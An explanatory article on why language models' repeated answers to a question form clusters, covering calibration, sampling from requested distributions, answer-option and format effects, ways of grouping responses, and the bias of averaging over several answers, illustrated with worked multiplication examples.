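Suppose a model answers each of 100 problems correctly in 60% of its responses, and its wrong answers are spread over many other numbers. The correct answer is then the most frequent one on practically every problem, so the model's confidence is 60% but its most frequent answers are close to 100% accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most frequent answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the responses.

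This is evidence against the uncertainty view for long calculations. If the other 40% of responses reflected real uncertainty, the leading answer would be wrong on about 40% of the problems. Instead, the other answers are almost never right, so they look more like calculation errors than plausible alternatives.

Raising the leading answer's probability would lower the model's loss, but the model would have to predict at the start which answer its reasoning will probably reach. It can't do that if finding the answer requires the reasoning.

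Generating a long text may also add variation. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares how predictable human text and base models' own text are to the models. Human text stayed about equally predictable throughout, but the models' own text became less predictable as it grew longer. Each unusual token becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so errors build up. On Wikipedia articles and stories, large models were affected almost as much as small ones. A similar build-up over a long solution could make the final answers more varied, though Cao and colleagues did not measure the distribution of final answers.

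Instruction-tuned models using a chain of thought were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

The explanation depends on whether a model can predict its answers before generating them. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested this directly, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model without changing the original ones.

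For each GSM8K question, the researchers collected 50 answers from a base model and trained the adapted version to produce those answers immediately, whether or not they were correct. Even when the base model had used a chain of thought, the adapted version had to give the final answer without any working.

They then measured the adapted version's loss on 2,000 new questions and subtracted the lowest loss any predictor could reach, which is above zero because the original answers vary. A small remaining gap means that the model can learn to predict its own answer distribution from the question alone.

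The experiment covered five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in each of the three response styles. The original model was also well calibrated where the gap was small. The gap was large for the chain-of-thought responses and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

This supports the theory, but 15 results from one model family on one set of questions are limited evidence. Most of the large gaps involved a chain of thought, which differs from a direct answer in many ways, including length. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are the most informative case, because the model wrote no long reasoning but still had trouble predicting its answers and was poorly calibrated.

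### What good calibration leaves open

Calibration of the leading answer doesn't show that the smaller clusters have the right sizes. Suppose a model's responses to each of 1,000 questions form three clusters, containing 60%, 30% and 10% of the responses. If the largest cluster is correct on 600 questions, the leading answers are perfectly calibrated, even if the smallest cluster is correct on all the other 400 and the middle one on none.

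Ruling this out would require full calibration, where the probabilities of all the answers match how often each is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues say this condition is too strong to hold in general, because correcting every possible error in the distribution would take more adjustments than a model can learn from its training data. The theory therefore gives good reason to trust the size of the largest cluster, on average, but not the sizes of the rest.

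Even the largest cluster can be misleading on a particular kind of question. A group of questions with 70% confidence might be half geography questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and half sports questions, which it gets right 50% of the time. The model's confidence would then be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but not for either subject.

Good calibration also doesn't establish why the clusters formed. Base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems that they answered directly, and these problems are generally unambiguous, with one exact answer. The different answers may come from rough calculation or from different methods, while training adjusts the share of the leading answer to match its accuracy. Uncertainty then describes the size of the leading cluster but doesn't explain why the model gives those particular other answers.

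### Sampling from a distribution that the model can describe

If cluster sizes reflect what a model has learned about the probabilities, a model that can state a distribution should also be able to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this by giving models a distribution in the prompt and asking for one answer per call. GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer in 98.7% of calls on average over six targets. The newer GPT-5.4 was less extreme:

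| Requested distribution | Requested share of the top answer | Top answer's share, GPT-4o | Top answer's share, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 between A and B | 70% | 100% | 77% |
| 70/30 between 5 and 4 | 70% | 100% | 86% |
| 50/50 between 1 and 5 | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| 50/30/20 among three options | 50% | 98% | 94.5% |
| 40/30/15/10/5 among five options | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Equal shares for 1 to 5 | 20% | 94.3% | 46% |

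GPT-5.4 split its answers on every target, but its top answer always had too large a share, averaging about 70% instead of the target 50%. Not all models newer than GPT-4o improved this much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call on five of the six targets and in 95% of calls on the sixth.

GPT-4o had processed the instructions correctly. When the researchers reversed the 70/30 split, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. It could also describe the distributions. On a similar set of five targets, the total variation distance (the share of responses that would have to change to match the target) averaged 0.52 for separate answers, but 0.03 when the model listed 20 draws in one response or stated the probabilities.

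The problem arises before the random draw. With the 70/30 instruction, GPT-4o gave A a probability about 2.5 million times that of B. Restoring the intended split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

These results don't contradict the findings on calibration, because an instruction to answer at random, unlike a factual question, has no correct answer for the model to be uncertain about. The results do show that a model can have accurate information about probabilities that its repeated answers don't reflect.

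The same gap appears with real opinion surveys. When GPT-4o estimated how the public would answer, its distribution was on average 0.22 from the actual survey results. Pooling its answers for 100 different personas instead gave a distance of 0.46.

Models also struggle to sample from a distribution described in words or code. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 problems that each called for a random outcome, such as the result of a short program. Eighty of the problems combined two or more distributions, to test whether models would cover several peaks. A model passed a problem unless a statistical test clearly rejected its 100 separate answers as draws from the correct distribution. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 32.6% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%.

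The models may have failed some of these problems because they misunderstood them, since many of the prompts didn't name the distribution. But reasoning first raised the pass rates of the four models tested by no more than 3.5 percentage points on the text and code problems.

### How instruction tuning changes cluster sizes

Base models also sample imperfectly, but instruction tuning makes the problem worse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on five requested distributions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

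OLMo 2's developers released a version from each training stage, so the researchers could follow the change from one stage to the next. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference optimization and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training alone doesn't seem to be the cause of the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 that received much more training on code and other text, but no instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model's.

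The base and tuned models received different types of prompt, which could explain some of the difference, so the researchers ran another experiment with a fixed prompt. They took the difference between the weights of the tuned and base models and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The average probability of Qwen2.5's top answer was 59% with none of the difference added, 85% with the full difference, and 95% with 1.25 times the difference. Instruction tuning therefore enlarged the leading cluster and shrank the others.

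Training on example responses made OLMo 2 worse at sampling, whereas the Mistral version trained this way stayed fairly well calibrated in tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. These results are compatible because a model can keep suitable confidence in its answers to factual questions while getting worse at varying its answers when instructed to.

*UnpredictaBench*, by Abaskohi and colleagues, is less consistent. It describes instruction tuning as slightly beneficial, but on the text and code problems, the base version of Qwen3.5-2B passed 16.6% and the tuned version 13.3%. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B also did better than its tuned version. Base models' greater variety isn't always an advantage, because they sometimes give values that the requested distribution rules out.

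### Differences between model families

Model families also differ in how strongly they favor one token. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write a long list of numbers in which each number had to appear with a set frequency, and recorded the token probabilities at each step. In one task, 2 had to make up 70% of the list, and 1, 3 and 4 had to make up 10% each.

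One group, the D-models (for "deterministic"), usually gave more than 90% of the probability to a single number at each step, but that number changed along the list. This group included Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The other group, the E-models (for "exploratory"), spread the probability more widely and came closer to the stated frequencies at each step. This group included Mistral Small, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

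The finished lists were about equally accurate in both groups. The D-models did slightly better when the target frequencies were nearly equal, and the E-models did better when one number had to appear much more often than the others. A model can therefore produce a list with the right proportions even when each step involves almost no randomness.

GPT-4o can be an E-model even though it gave nearly the same answer every time in separate calls, because each number in a list can depend on the earlier ones. When it wrote lists of only one number, it again missed the requested distributions by a wide margin. With lists of 20, it matched them closely but put the numbers in almost the same order every time. This suggests that it was composing a list with suitable proportions, not making 20 random draws.

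The difference between the groups also appears on ordinary questions. Gu and colleagues gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability of the top answer letter. For Qwen2.5, this probability was usually close to 100%, while for Mistral Small it was lower and varied more. Repeated answers to a question could therefore form one cluster in Qwen2.5 and two in Mistral Small, even if both models had learned equally conflicting information.

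## The view that the question format or the analysis creates the clusters

On this view, some clusters are weak evidence of how a model solves a question, because they come from the answer options, the required format or the way researchers group the responses. A model's answers could then cluster under one format but not another.

Answer options can split a single peak just as rounding can. If a model's estimates of the number of seats in a theatre are normally distributed with a mean of 1,400 and a standard deviation of 200, and it picks the closest of the options 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, about 69% of its answers will be 1,000 and 31% will be 2,000. Pure guessing among four options can also produce clusters, because each option gets about 25% of the guesses and so passes a threshold of 20%.

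### Preferences among the options

A model can choose the same option almost every time, even without the information needed to answer. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, tested GPT-4o on nine questions from a reading test, each with a passage and three possible answers. He withheld the passage and asked each question 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

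The answers were in random order, so a preference for one position would have spread the model's choices evenly over all three. The model must therefore have chosen based on the content of the answer. Bradley considers leaked test data an unlikely cause, because a model trained on the answer key should tend to choose the correct answer.

He then removed the question as well and told the model to choose an answer from the list. Its preferences were still strong. On one of the three questions, it favored the same answer as before, so the options alone were enough to produce the peak. On another, it switched to a different answer, so the question had affected the original choice.

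Such preferences aren't always arbitrary, because options can contain clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models that saw only the options beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Models also seem to use these clues when they have the whole question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models often reason about full questions with strategies they also use when they see only the options.

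Answers that agree 99% of the time form one cluster, so Bradley's most striking results show how the options can create a single cluster but don't show how they can create two. Where answers do split, the totals are harder to interpret because Bradley randomized the order of the options, so each total combines six prompts, one for each order. A model that always chose the first option would produce three equal clusters in such a total, even though its answer would never vary within any one order. But Bradley found that choices were much more even across positions than across answers, so position can't be the main cause of the uneven totals.

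### The order of the options

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) directly tested the effect of the order of the answer options on 48 graduate-level questions with four options each. Each question received 50 responses in the original order and 50 in each of two random orders. For GPT-4.1 mini, the most frequent answer was correct on 50% of the questions in the original order and on 29% after shuffling. For the larger GPT-4.1, the figure fell from 46% to 39%. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the smaller model's 95% intervals, 35% to 65% and 19% to 41%, overlap.

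The content of the leading answer is better evidence. The same answer led in every order on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Chance alone would rarely change the leading answer so often, because when Ding repeated the same questions in a fixed format, the leading answer had an average share of 82% for GPT-4.1 mini and 89% for GPT-4.1.

Both models also favored the letter D on only about 15% of the questions, although it was correct on 25% of them in the original order. This bias against D doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle and should have been roughly even after it. The models may have been trained on the questions with the answers in their original order, or the fall may be partly due to chance.

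Other systems choose D most often. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions, C for 12, and A and B for 8 each. D was also the last option, so the preference could have been for the letter or the position.

Ding's experiment had no matching set of repeats in the original order. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. They gave 1,700 exam questions to several models eight times in a fixed order and eight times in varying orders, and measured the share of questions on which a model gave more than one answer. Varying the order raised this share by about 26 percentage points for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It raised the share by only 2.1 to 7.2 points for six current language models. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changed its answer on 46.3%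 of the questions in a fixed order and on 51.1% in varying orders.

Most of the variation in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's answers therefore needs another explanation. A fixed order is the same in every response, so it can't make one response differ from the next, though it can still affect which answers are common.

Average accuracy can hide these effects. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1 Sol's number of correct answers out of 1,700 rose by only six, but the model changed its choice on 170 questions. It went from right to wrong on 56, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52.

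Even options that a model has effectively ruled out can influence its choice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, only a few of which were serious candidates. When the researchers shuffled only the other options, 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's changed. A preference for particular letters or positions can't explain these changes, because the candidates kept the same letters and positions. Shuffling only the candidates changed about as many answers.

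### Limits on the form of the answer

A question without options can still restrict the answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name an example from each of 96 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh then repeated the prompts without the one-word limit and recorded the first example each reply gave as its answer.

Many of the leading answers hardly changed:

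| Category | Leading answer | Share with the one-word limit | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 94% | 95% |
| Flower | rose | 93% | 85% |
| Fruit | apple | 83% | 84% |
| Color | blue | 81% | 77% |

For painters, however, the one-word limit changed the most common answer. The models named Picasso 59% of the time with the limit, but named Vincent van Gogh most often without it. Picasso is usually known by one word, so the limit favors him. A researcher who saw only the one-word replies might wrongly conclude that Picasso is also the most common answer without the limit.

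The wording of the category can matter even more. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, the answers included diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%). When he asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond. At a threshold of 20%, the first wording gives three clusters and the second gives one.

However, these percentages combine many models, so they don't show whether any single model's answers split. Claude Fable 5, for example, answered mango in all eight responses. Pooling those responses with eight from a model that always answers apple would produce two clusters, although neither model varied its answer.

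### Grouping metaphors about time

Researchers have the most freedom when analyzing free-text responses, and their choices can determine how many clusters they find. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the responses "form just two primary clusters", one for time as a river and the other for time as a weaver.

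The researchers' evidence was a chart of the responses. A program converted each response into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to two dimensions to plot it. Responses that differ only in the discarded dimensions land in the same place on such a chart.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the claim with 2,150 responses from 43 models in the original project, though not the exact set behind the chart. Two dimensions captured only about 18% of the variation in these responses. The researchers then looked for clusters with three methods that use many more dimensions:

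| Method | Setting | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the responses as a mixture of compact groups | 128 dimensions | 42 |
| The same | 256 dimensions | 44 |
| Look for regions where responses are dense | At least 15 responses per cluster | 5 |
| The same | At least 50 responses per cluster | 2 |
| Link each response to similar ones and look for weakly connected parts | 20 links per response | 4 |
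| The same | 50 links per response | 2 |

The same responses can form anywhere from 2 to 44 clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the settings that give two clusters deliberately coarse, but they acknowledge that the mixture method can split the data too finely. It could put two river metaphors in separate clusters because they are worded differently, so the 44 clusters may not represent 44 different ideas.

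To count ideas directly, the researchers had a language model read each response and record what it compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 responses. A thief was the second most common comparison, at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in 3.3%. The responses therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two main ideas. A second language-model reader, which saw only the text, agreed with the first about whether a river was present for 98 of 100 responses.

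Counting by meaning also involves choices, such as how to count a response that lists several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected another 750 responses from 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. At a threshold of 10%, these would be four clusters. But 132 of the responses listed several metaphors, and each was counted once for every idea in its list. Of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and no other idea was dominant.

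This re-analysis corrects the description of the pooled responses but does not show how any one model's answers are distributed. For example, only 5 of the 15 models produced the lists.

### Clusters that the format can't explain

Questions with open numerical answers provide the strongest evidence against the format view. The AIME problem about binomial coefficients has no answer options, and grouping its whole-number answers takes no judgement, yet most responses were 0 or 501. Nothing in the answer format suggests 501. The format also can't explain missed carries in plain addition problems.

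A stricter test is to reword the question without changing the problem. If the answers still gather at the same values, the original wording didn't create the clusters. If only the share of responses at each value changes, the wording affects how often the model gives each answer but doesn't explain why those answers occur. The 16 AIME responses don't test rewording, so they rule out an effect of answer options but not of wording.

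The reply also covers only some open questions. Ding found that wrong answers to AIME problems were often scattered over many numbers or unreadable by the grading program, so there was no stable wrong answer to explain.

Even where the format matters, it may explain only part of the clustering. Offering three options limits a model to three answers, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer almost every time. This choice may come from associations in the training text or from a faulty method of guessing.

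### Checks on format, grouping and grading

Researchers can detect most of these effects with the following checks:

- **Repeat the original prompt before changing it.** The repeats show how much the answers vary anyway. The comparison should use the same number of responses in each condition, as Song and colleagues did.
- **Reorder the options and count answers by content.** With four options, four rotations put each option in every position once. To separate a preference for the letter D from one for the last position, the letters have to move as well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares accuracy before and after shuffling and tests whether the model chooses all letters equally often. The accuracy comparison alone would miss most of GPT-6.1 Sol's 170 changes.
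- **Change the format and the wording.** This includes asking the question without options or without a word limit. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) combines variations of several parts of a prompt, which can show which part causes a change. Three wordings in four orders, with 50 responses to each combination, take 600 responses per question.
- **Analyse each model and prompt separately before pooling.** Otherwise, differences between models or prompts can look like a split within one model.
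- **Try several grouping methods and settings, then read responses from each group.** A cluster that appears under only one setting is weak evidence. Responses that give several answers need their own category.
- **Check the grading program.** Unreadable responses should not count as a shared answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) describes a model whose measured accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts when a program graded it by rigid rules. With a language model as the judge, the range was only 17 percentage points wide.
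- **Check the answer key.** Bradley also examined the results of 37 models on a test of over 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of these cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

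## How to tell the explanations apart, and the biases each predicts

Suppose a model answers "What is 47 × 86?" many times, and 60% of its answers are 4,042, which is correct, while the other 40% are 4,300. The average is 0.6 × 4,042 + 0.4 × 4,300 = 4,145.2, which no response gave.

The wrong answer to 47 × 86 is 4,300, which is 258 too high. Rounding 47 up to 50 before multiplying produces exactly this error, because it adds 3 × 86. The model could also have learned in training to associate 4,300 with this product. A slip in a single digit can't explain the answer, because 4,300 differs from the correct answer, 4,042, in three digits. A slip of one in the hundreds place, for example, would give 4,142.

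The average is about 3 away from 4,142, so a researcher who recorded only averages could mistake the two clusters for an error in one digit.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations on five tests. Its last row gives the bias each explanation predicts, meaning the direction in which the average answer tends to be wrong.

| Test | Different strategies | Remembered answer | Approximate calculation | Uncertainty | Format or analysis |
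|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the responses by method | Each method has its own typical answer | Responses that show the same working can still split | One method gives several answers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Change the numbers in the question | The wrong answer moves to the value that the same method now gives | The wrong answer stays the same or disappears | The wrong answer stays a typical distance from the correct one | No clear prediction | The peaks follow the options or the grouping |
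| Compare the gap with place values | It matches only by chance, but may equal a skipped step | It matches only by chance | It often matches | It matches only by chance | It matches only if the options or rounding create such gaps |
| Clarify the question | The clusters merge only if the method changes | Little effect | Little effect | The clusters merge if the question was ambiguous | The clusters merge only if the format changes |
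| Reorder the answer options | The same answers lead | The same answers lead | The same answers lead | The same answers lead | Different answers can lead |
| Predicted bias | Towards the result of the faulty method | Towards the old or familiar answer | Up or down by place values, which may cancel | Towards answers common in the training text | Towards favored options or positions |

These predictions assume that only one cause is at work.

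Measuring the gap takes no new responses, so it is a sensible place to start. Only 9 of the whole numbers from 1 to 300 are multiples of 47 or 86, so a gap of 3 × 86 is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also suggests that 47 was rounded to 50. Rounding 86 to 90 would give 4,230, rounding both numbers would give 4,500, and rounding the correct product to the nearest hundred would give 4,000.

One can also compare the size of the gap with a model's usual errors. The multiplication problems that Bolton and colleagues used include every pair of two-digit numbers, including 47 × 86. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers across the set were off by 1.1% on average, while 4,300 is off by 6.4%, so a cluster at 4,300 would be unusual for that model.

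A gap can also equal a step that the response left out. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, describe three common methods:

- Column multiplication works through the digits and carries, as children learn to do at school.
- Decomposition splits one number into parts: 40 × 86 + 7 × 86 = 3,440 + 602.
- Rounding with a correction multiplies a convenient number and then adjusts: 50 × 86 − 3 × 86 = 4,300 − 258.

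All three methods give 4,042 if the model completes them. The rounding method gives 4,300 if its last step, the correction, is left out. A model might reach 4,300 by using a method that has no correction, which the strategy view explains, or by setting out to correct the result and then omitting the step, which the approximate-calculation view explains. The model's written working can sometimes distinguish the two cases, for example if the model mentions a correction but never makes it.

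Clarifying the question does little to tell the explanations apart here. If some responses treat the question as a request for a rough figure, adding "Give the exact product" should merge the clusters. But that instruction also discourages rounding, so the strategy view predicts the same result. Reordering the answer options isn't possible, because the question has none.

### The bias of an average over several clusters

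The mixture formula also gives the bias of the average answer. Let t be the correct answer, w_z the share of responses that come from component z, and m_z the average answer in that component. The average over all responses is Σ w_z × m_z. Because the shares add up to 1, subtracting t from this average is the same as subtracting it from each component's average:

bias = Σ w_z × m_z − t = Σ w_z × (m_z − t)

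The overall bias is therefore the weighted sum of the components' biases. In the example, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 258 = 103.2.

The explanations predict different biases, even if 60% of the answers are correct in every case:

- If 40% of responses round 47 up to 50, the average is 103.2 too high. The same habit makes the average too low when it rounds down. For 43 × 86, which is 3,698, rounding to 40 gives 3,440 and the bias is −103.2.
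- If 40% of responses give a remembered 4,300, the bias depends on how far that number is from the correct answer. On 47 × 87, which is 4,089, it is 0.4 × 211 = 84.4.
- If 40% of responses have a hundreds digit that is one too high, the bias is only 40. If half of these slips go up, to 4,142, and half go down, to 3,942, the bias is zero.
- If the clusters express uncertainty and every share matches the chance that its answer is right, the biases cancel across questions. For the singer's year of birth (1948 in 70% of the answers, 1950 in 30%), the average is 1948.6. On many such questions, the average is 0.6 too high 70% of the time and 1.4 too low 30% of the time, which comes to zero.
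- If a model guesses evenly among the options 3,942, 4,042, 4,142 and 4,300, its average answer is 4,106.5. The bias of 64.5 comes entirely from the options that the researcher chose.

An average error close to zero across many questions can therefore hide a large bias on each of them. A test with equal numbers of problems like 47 × 86 and 43 × 86 would show no overall bias from rounding.

### Why more samples don't remove the bias

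With n independent responses, the expected squared error of their average is:

bias² + variance/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. In the example, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 258², or about 15,975.

| Responses averaged | Typical random error (standard deviation) | Bias | Combined error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126.4 | 103.2 | 163.2 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 103.2 | 110.7 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 103.2 | 104.0 |
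| 1,000 | 4.0 | 103.2 | 103.3 |

The average settles down as the sample grows, but it settles at 4,145.2 instead of 4,042.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures how much this matters in practice. Fifteen open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, gave a total of 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. Because the correct answers range from tiny fractions to enormous numbers, the paper measures errors in orders of magnitude, where an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

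They split each error into three parts: the model's overall bias (μ), a further bias that all its answers to one question share, and a remainder that differs from one answer to the next. If A is the variance of the shared part between questions and B is the average variance of the remainder, the expected squared error of an average of N answers is:

μ² + A + B/N

In the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by at most 5.4%, compared with a single answer. If the answers to each question had been just as far from the truth but equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

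Making the answers more varied didn't help much either. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models increased the typical spread of answers to a question from 0.100 to 0.438 orders of magnitude, but changed the error of a ten-answer average by at most about 1%.

All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at about 2 million in the median model. But this trend accounted for only 17% of the shared error. A correction fitted on some of the questions and applied to the others removed the overall bias but left the errors on individual questions almost unchanged.

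When the clusters are unequal, the error of the median answer can be lower than μ² + A, although Fortuna and Bertalanič argue that this lower limit also applies to the median. In the multiplication example, 60% of the answers are 4,042, which is correct, so the median of a large sample has no error even though the average is off by 103.2. Their measurements don't show how often this happens, because they didn't report whether the answers to a question formed clusters. The models they tested were also fairly small and had their reasoning modes turned off.

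### Changing the numbers

As in the shop example, changing the numbers can separate a faulty method from a memory, but only if the two explanations then predict different answers:

| Question | Correct answer | Rounding the first number to 50 | Remembered 4,300 | Hundreds digit one too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 86 | 4,042 | 4,300 | 4,300 | 4,142 |
| 48 × 86 | 4,128 | 4,300 | 4,300 | 4,228 |
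| 47 × 87 | 4,089 | 4,350 | 4,300 | 4,189 |

Changing 86 to 87 separates the two explanations. Rounding 47 to 50 now gives 50 × 87 = 4,350, while memory of the old answer still gives 4,300. If the second cluster moves to 4,350, memory can't explain it, and if it stays at 4,300, rounding can't explain it. Changing 47 to 48 doesn't separate them, because both numbers round to 50 and both explanations still predict 4,300.

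The cluster might also disappear, which would be less conclusive. A memory tied to the exact question could fail when a digit changes, as the altered-problem results suggest, but the model might also round less often. The table can't separate these two explanations because it predicts only where the wrong answers will be, not how common they are.

A poor choice of numbers can hide a faulty method completely. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of how AI tutors assess students' reasoning, gives the example of (−8) − (−5). Some students subtract 5 from 8 and make the result negative, which gives the correct answer, −3, even though they have misunderstood how to subtract a negative number. The same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), which is 3. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases where faulty reasoning led to a correct answer. In the multiplication example, 50 × 86 would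 be a bad test question because a response that leaves out the correction is still right.

Balter and colleagues chose numbers to separate their three methods. They estimated how much work each method takes on a problem and kept the problem only if one method clearly took the least. This gave them 1,000 problems. Rounding suits 49 × 51 (50² − 1), decomposition suits 47 × 60, and column multiplication suits 79 × 68.

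If a model chooses its method to suit the numbers, the wrong answers that come from rounding should become rarer as the first number moves away from 50. Balter and colleagues looked for signs of this in two Qwen3-VL models by measuring how probable each method's opening sentence was. The method that a problem was built to favor ranked as most probable in only 28.5% to 34.0% of cases, close to the rate expected from guessing among three methods. The models may not adapt their method to the numbers, or the researchers' opening sentences may be a poor measure of whether they do.

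Finding a cluster's new position takes few responses. If 40% of the answers to 47 × 87 are still wrong in the same way, a sample of 20 will almost certainly contain several of them. Detecting a change in the cluster's size takes many more. A researcher needs about 350 responses to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% with a standard significance test.

### Prescribing a method

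A researcher can also tell the model how to solve the problem. For example, the instruction might be to multiply 47 by 6 and by 80 and then add the results, which gives the exact answer, 282 + 3,760 = 4,042. If the cluster at 4,300 came from responses that round, it should disappear under this instruction.

The answer 4,300 could also disappear if memory had caused it, because writing out the steps may favor the computed answer. The result is more informative if 4,300 still appears. If the model correctly writes 282 and 3,760 but then answers 4,300, it hasn't rounded 47, so a remembered answer becomes the more likely explanation. A mistake in the final addition would usually give a value closer to 4,042.

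The researcher can also tell the model to round without correcting the result. The model should then answer 4,300 almost every time, and 4,350 for 47 × 87. This test shows what the method produces, but not whether the model uses it without being told to.

In the choice/no-choice method, psychologists let participants solve some problems any way they like and require them to use one given strategy on others. Siegler and Lemaire introduced it in 1997 to get unbiased estimates of how well each strategy works, according to *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use*. Free choice alone can be misleading because people may use a strategy mainly on the problems that suit it.

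The same design would allow a numerical test of the strategy view. Suppose that prescribed exact multiplication gives 4,042 in 95% of responses. Prescribed rounding gives 4,300 in 90% and 4,042 in 10%, because the model sometimes adds the correction anyway. If the working in the free responses shows exact multiplication 56% of the time and rounding 44% of the time, the mixture formula predicts:

- 4,042: 0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.10 = 57.6%
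- 4,300: 0.44 × 0.90 = 39.6%

This is close to the observed 60% and 40%, so strategies could explain both clusters. If the working instead showed rounding in only 20% of the free responses, the formula would predict 18% at 4,300. More than half of that cluster would then need another explanation, unless the written working doesn't match what the model did.

The design also needs a neutral instruction of similar length as a control. Cui, Long and colleagues used one with Qwen2.5 models in *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026). They grouped solutions by the models' internal activity, identified seven candidate strategies and kept the five they could reliably produce with prompts. Short instructions shifted the solutions 88% as far as complete examples did, while neutral instructions had almost no effect.

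Without instructions, the models tended to use one main strategy on each problem. When all the initial attempts failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than sampling again without instructions. This suggests that telling a model which method to use can produce answers that ordinary sampling rarely does. A new answer obtained this way is therefore weak evidence about the original clusters, because the model may hardly ever use that method on its own.

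### Why a prescribed method can change accuracy

The calculation above assumes that a method works equally well whether or not the model chose it. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* that this is often doubtful. They extracted strategies from human and model solutions to 4,895 competition-level problems and gave them, one at a time, to two small reasoning models. Strategies that appeared often in solutions did not necessarily lead to higher accuracy when given as instructions, and even a correct and relevant strategy could fail to help.

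If the model became less accurate when told to use exact multiplication, that would not prove it had been using another method. It might multiply correctly in its own way but have trouble following the researcher's steps.

Balter and colleagues found a much larger effect when they trained models to use a particular method. They used LoRA to make three versions of each Qwen3-VL model, one for each multiplication method, and tested every version on 144 problems. Of the 432 comparisons for the smaller model, 1 answer improved and 113 got worse. For the larger model, 4 improved and 117 got worse. Roughly half of the originally correct answers became wrong.

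They trained another version only to imitate the layout of written working, without any particular multiplication method. It also got worse much more often than it improved, so much of the damage may come from the training and not from the methods. Prompts may do less harm because they don't change a model's weights, but experiments with prompts need a control too.

Prescribed steps can also raise accuracy. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that got one of three multiplications right on its own and all three right when given the steps and a worked example. Three problems are very few, but the result illustrates why we may not be able to infer the cause from a smaller wrong cluster. If clear steps reduce every type of mistake, the cluster will shrink whatever caused it.

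If calculation slips cause the errors, handing the arithmetic to a program should remove them. Fortuna and Bertalanič had a group of five models list the quantities to multiply while a program worked out the product. The average error instead rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

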